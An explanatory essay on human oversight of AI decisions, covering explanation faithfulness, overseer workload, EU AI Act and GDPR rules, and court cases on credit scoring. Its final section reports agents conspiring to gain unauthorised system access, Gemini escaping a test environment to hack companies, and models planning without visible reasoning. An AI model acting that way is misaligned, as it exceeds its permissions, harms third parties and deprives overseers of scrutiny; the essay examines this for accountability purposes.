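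In the insurance example, a person makes every rejection and can give her own reasons for it. Buijsman thinks the automatic approvals need no explanation beyond the system's reliability, since nobody complains about receiving a payment.

But the system still decides whose claims get scrutiny. If it tends to give low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, they will wait longer, answer more questions and probably have more claims rejected, since nobody rejects the claims the system pays automatically. Every rejection might come with honest, relevant reasons that don't mention the neighbourhood. The sepsis system could likewise steer doctors away from a diagnosis by never suggesting the test for it. Buijsman's arrangement gives the individual a decision she can contest, but an auditor would still have to find out what the hidden system relies on.

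### What else an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, in which an overseer gathers evidence of a problem until she has enough to act. An explanation can supply some of that evidence, but even a perfect explanation doesn't give her the time or the authority to use it.

To intervene, the overseer needs permission, the necessary skills, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to take responsibility. Intervening also has to be practical. If each override requires a long form and a conversation with a manager, she will probably make fewer of them, even when she sees the mistakes clearly.

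Suppose the bank's officer has to clear 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and the model is right 95% of the time. She has four minutes for each, and about six of them will be wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. If the bank adds an explanation that takes three minutes to read without lowering her target, it may well make her oversight worse.

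Adding overseers doesn't always improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. They concluded that the organisation needed to define the roles more clearly.

Ben Green doubts that laws can fix this by requiring a human overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then let the public review its case.

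Green's proposal would also apply to explanations. A bank that cited its explanations as a safeguard would have to show that its own officers caught more mistakes with them than without them, and much of the published evidence gives no reason to expect that they would.

### What European law requires

The European Union has written several of these ideas into law. Three articles of its AI Act deal with high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions.

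| Rule | Who benefits | What they must be able to get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Enough transparency to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
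| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

None of the four provisions sets a test of faithfulness. Could the bank then comply by using its letter-writing program, which produces convincing reasons that have nothing to do with the network?

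Under Article 13, a provider must give users correct and clear instructions that include information about the system's accuracy. Only "where applicable" must the instructions also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain an output, so the article doesn't guarantee an explanation of every output. The instructions would be incorrect if they described the letters as the network's reasons. They could correctly describe the letters as imitations of what loan officers used to write, but the letters still wouldn't help the bank interpret the outputs.

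Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The letters would make both harder. However, the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so a provider might be able to satisfy it with reliable estimates of uncertainty and no explanations. Article 26 addresses part of Green's complaint by requiring organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require them to show beforehand that the overseers catch mistakes.

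For Article 86, the answer depends on whether the officer or the network made the decision. If the officer just followed the network, the applicant's debts weren't a main element of the decision, and a letter that cites them is false. If the officer reviewed the file herself and refused because of the debts, the letter could be a true account of the decision even though it is unfaithful to the network. The bank would still have to explain what part the network played. This distinction fits Buijsman's view that the decision is what needs explaining, but it also gives the bank a motive to exaggerate its officers' role in decisions.

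The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR more strictly. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation can't meet the standard.

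The Court also ruled that a company can't satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, because the customer wouldn't understand it. A printout of the bank's network would therefore be inadequate, even though it would be perfectly faithful. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how much a change in their personal data would have affected the result.

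This is a sensible suggestion, but a true counterfactual can leave out race even when the network uses it, as happened with the white law students. A bank could follow the Court's suggestion exactly and still leave an applicant unaware of the factor she would most want to challenge.

This right applies to automated decisions, so the bank might argue that it doesn't apply when officers make the decisions. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply if an officer nearly always follows the score.

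The applicant usually can't tell whether the explanation she receives is faithful. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, the Court requires it to show the information to a regulator or a judge, who weighs the two sides' interests. A regulator with access to the model could also alter the debts in the applicant's file and check whether the output changes. If nobody runs such tests, a bank that breaks the rule by sending a convincing but unfaithful explanation is unlikely to be caught.

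### When nobody can inspect the reasoning

These laws were written mainly for decisions about people. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem of accountability more severe. O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* describes a series of incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI's internal agents conspired for several days to get unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. The paper argues that, for the sake of accountability, developers shouldn't make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise.

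An AI agent that carries out a break-in can't answer for it in court. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent, which isn't one, could break the law. The people who built or deployed the agent have to answer for it, and their responsibility may depend on what they could have foreseen. If the agent's written reasoning shows it planning the break-in over several days, investigators can ask why nobody read it. But newer models are increasingly able to plan without writing anything down, which would make it easier for the company to claim it had no warning.

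Courts have never had direct access to a defendant's reasoning, so they infer her intent from what she did. They could draw similar inferences from the record of an agent's actions. A legislature could also make companies liable for the damage their agents do, whatever the reasons, much as some laws do for keepers of dangerous animals. Under such a law, Hugging Face would have a claim for its losses even if nobody ever explained the attack.

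Liability of this kind would give OpenAI a strong motive to prevent another attack, but its engineers would still have to work out what to change. The agents might have misunderstood their instructions, or they might have learned in training that getting past a barrier earns a reward. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but not the second, and a log of the agents' actions could look the same in both cases.
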